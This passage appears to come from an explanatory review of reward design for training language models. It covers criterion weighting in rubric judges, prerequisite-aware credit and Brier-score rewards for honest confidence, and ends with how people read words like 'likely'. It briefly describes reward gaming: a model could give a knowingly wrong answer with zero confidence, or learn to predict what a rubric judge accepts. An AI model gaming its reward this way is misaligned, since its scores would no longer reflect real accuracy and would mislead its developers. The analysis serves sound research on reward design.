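| Weights | RubricBench | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Chosen directly by an AI model | 77.8% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Adjusted for correlation | 78.0% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| From comparisons between criteria | 79.5% | not tested | not tested |

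Equal weights scored lowest each time, but never by more than about three and a half percentage points. The JudgeBench test used only 350 pairs, so the gap between the second and third rows there is about three pairs. Yang and colleagues also chose their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may inflate its scores.

Other results suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than their weights. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the same correlation adjustment. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which ranks AI research agents, the same agent came first under five weightings, but a different one won when the researchers dropped one of the two groups of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 37.2% when trained with importance labels and 38.8% without them, but only 34.9% when trained with just the essential criteria. Similarly, Clancey and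 Cooper had found that rounding MYCIN's certainty factors hardly changed the treatments it recommended.

A criterion's written weight may also differ from its real influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. If answers that meet one criterion score 30 points higher on average than those that fail it, and the gap for another criterion is 10 points, the first has three times the influence even when the weights are equal. Rescaling the scores to remove this difference lowered the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% in one test, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its noise.

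### Other ways to combine criteria

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which produced their best results overall. A judge that sees all the criteria together can detect that two of them concern the same omission, which a fixed sum cannot do. But nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, returned to Bayesian networks. Some criteria make sense only if others hold. An answer should not get full credit for using evidence well, for instance, if its facts are wrong. Their method draws an arrow from the first condition to the second and reduces the credit when the first is doubtful:

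adjusted probability = p × [r + (1 − r) × λ]

Here p is the judge's probability that the answer uses evidence well, r is the probability that its facts are right, and λ is the share of the credit still given if the facts are wrong. If p is 0.9, r is 0.3 and λ is 0.2, the adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.40.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 on a set of HealthBench questions after training with these rewards, compared with 56.7 after training with a plain weighted sum. A stricter version, which removed all credit whenever a condition failed, scored 54.6, so treating the conditions as uncertain helped. The researchers set λ by hand, at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. The method handles prerequisites but not duplicates, so it would not fix the bicarbonate rubric.

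### Rewarding honest confidence

For questions with a known answer, developers can reward correct answers without a rubric. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt does not increase the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, q, with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, from the usual reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

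reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if the model reports 0.7, and one with a 40% chance averages at most 0.16.

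The formula has to keep the usual reward, because a model trained on the Brier score alone could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Even with the usual reward included, some proper scoring rules don't work. With the logarithmic score, a model that is right half the time and says so would get an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty can never exceed 1.

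The researchers tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions the model had not trained on.

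| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Usual reward minus the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Telling the ordinary model to think about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with similar accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, however, the error still averaged 0.21, which is large.

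Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always reports 62% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. The trained model did only slightly better on HotpotQA, scoring 0.21. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the ordinary model.

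The model's confidences were not always coherent either. The researchers asked the same question repeatedly and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions. Anyone who bet at the odds implied by those confidences could lose money whatever the answer was. The scoring rule rewards each confidence separately, so training makes the confidences consistent only to the extent that it makes each one accurate.

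*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds a measure of confidence in the model's reasoning, to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. All such methods need a reliable way to check whether the answer was right. For open-ended medical advice, the only check may be a judge with a rubric, and the model would then learn to predict what the judge will accept.

### What "likely" means

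Chatbots often express doubt in words, and readers interpret those words differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pooled several older studies and found averages of 85% for "very likely", 72% for "quite likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". Even within one of those studies, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%.

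People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than a rare one. When researchers control for how common the event is, people give a higher number if the consequences are severe. A patient may therefore take "a possible tumour" to be more probable than "a possible cold sore", even if the doctor had the same number in mind for both.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared how people and language models interpret expressions of uncertainty. In the study, 94 people gave numbers for 14 expressions in sentences such as one in which Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets. They could not know whether the statements were true, so they had to base their numbers on the expressions. On average, they gave higher numbers for more confident expressions.

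Language models translate such words into numbers much as people do, according to earlier work described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). But when a statement can be checked, a model gives a higher number for the same word if it believes the statement is true. People do this too, but much less. For example, if a chatbot calls a diagnosis "likely", an AI judge that agrees with the diagnosis may read more confidence into the word than one that doubts it.

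The paper also notes that people agree on the meaning of five expressions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", well enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them in standard scales. One of the five is "possible", and agreement on it is hard to reconcile with a range of 17% to 89%. A chatbot trained to report 0.7 accurately would lose much of that precision if it said only "likely", so it would do better to give the number as well.
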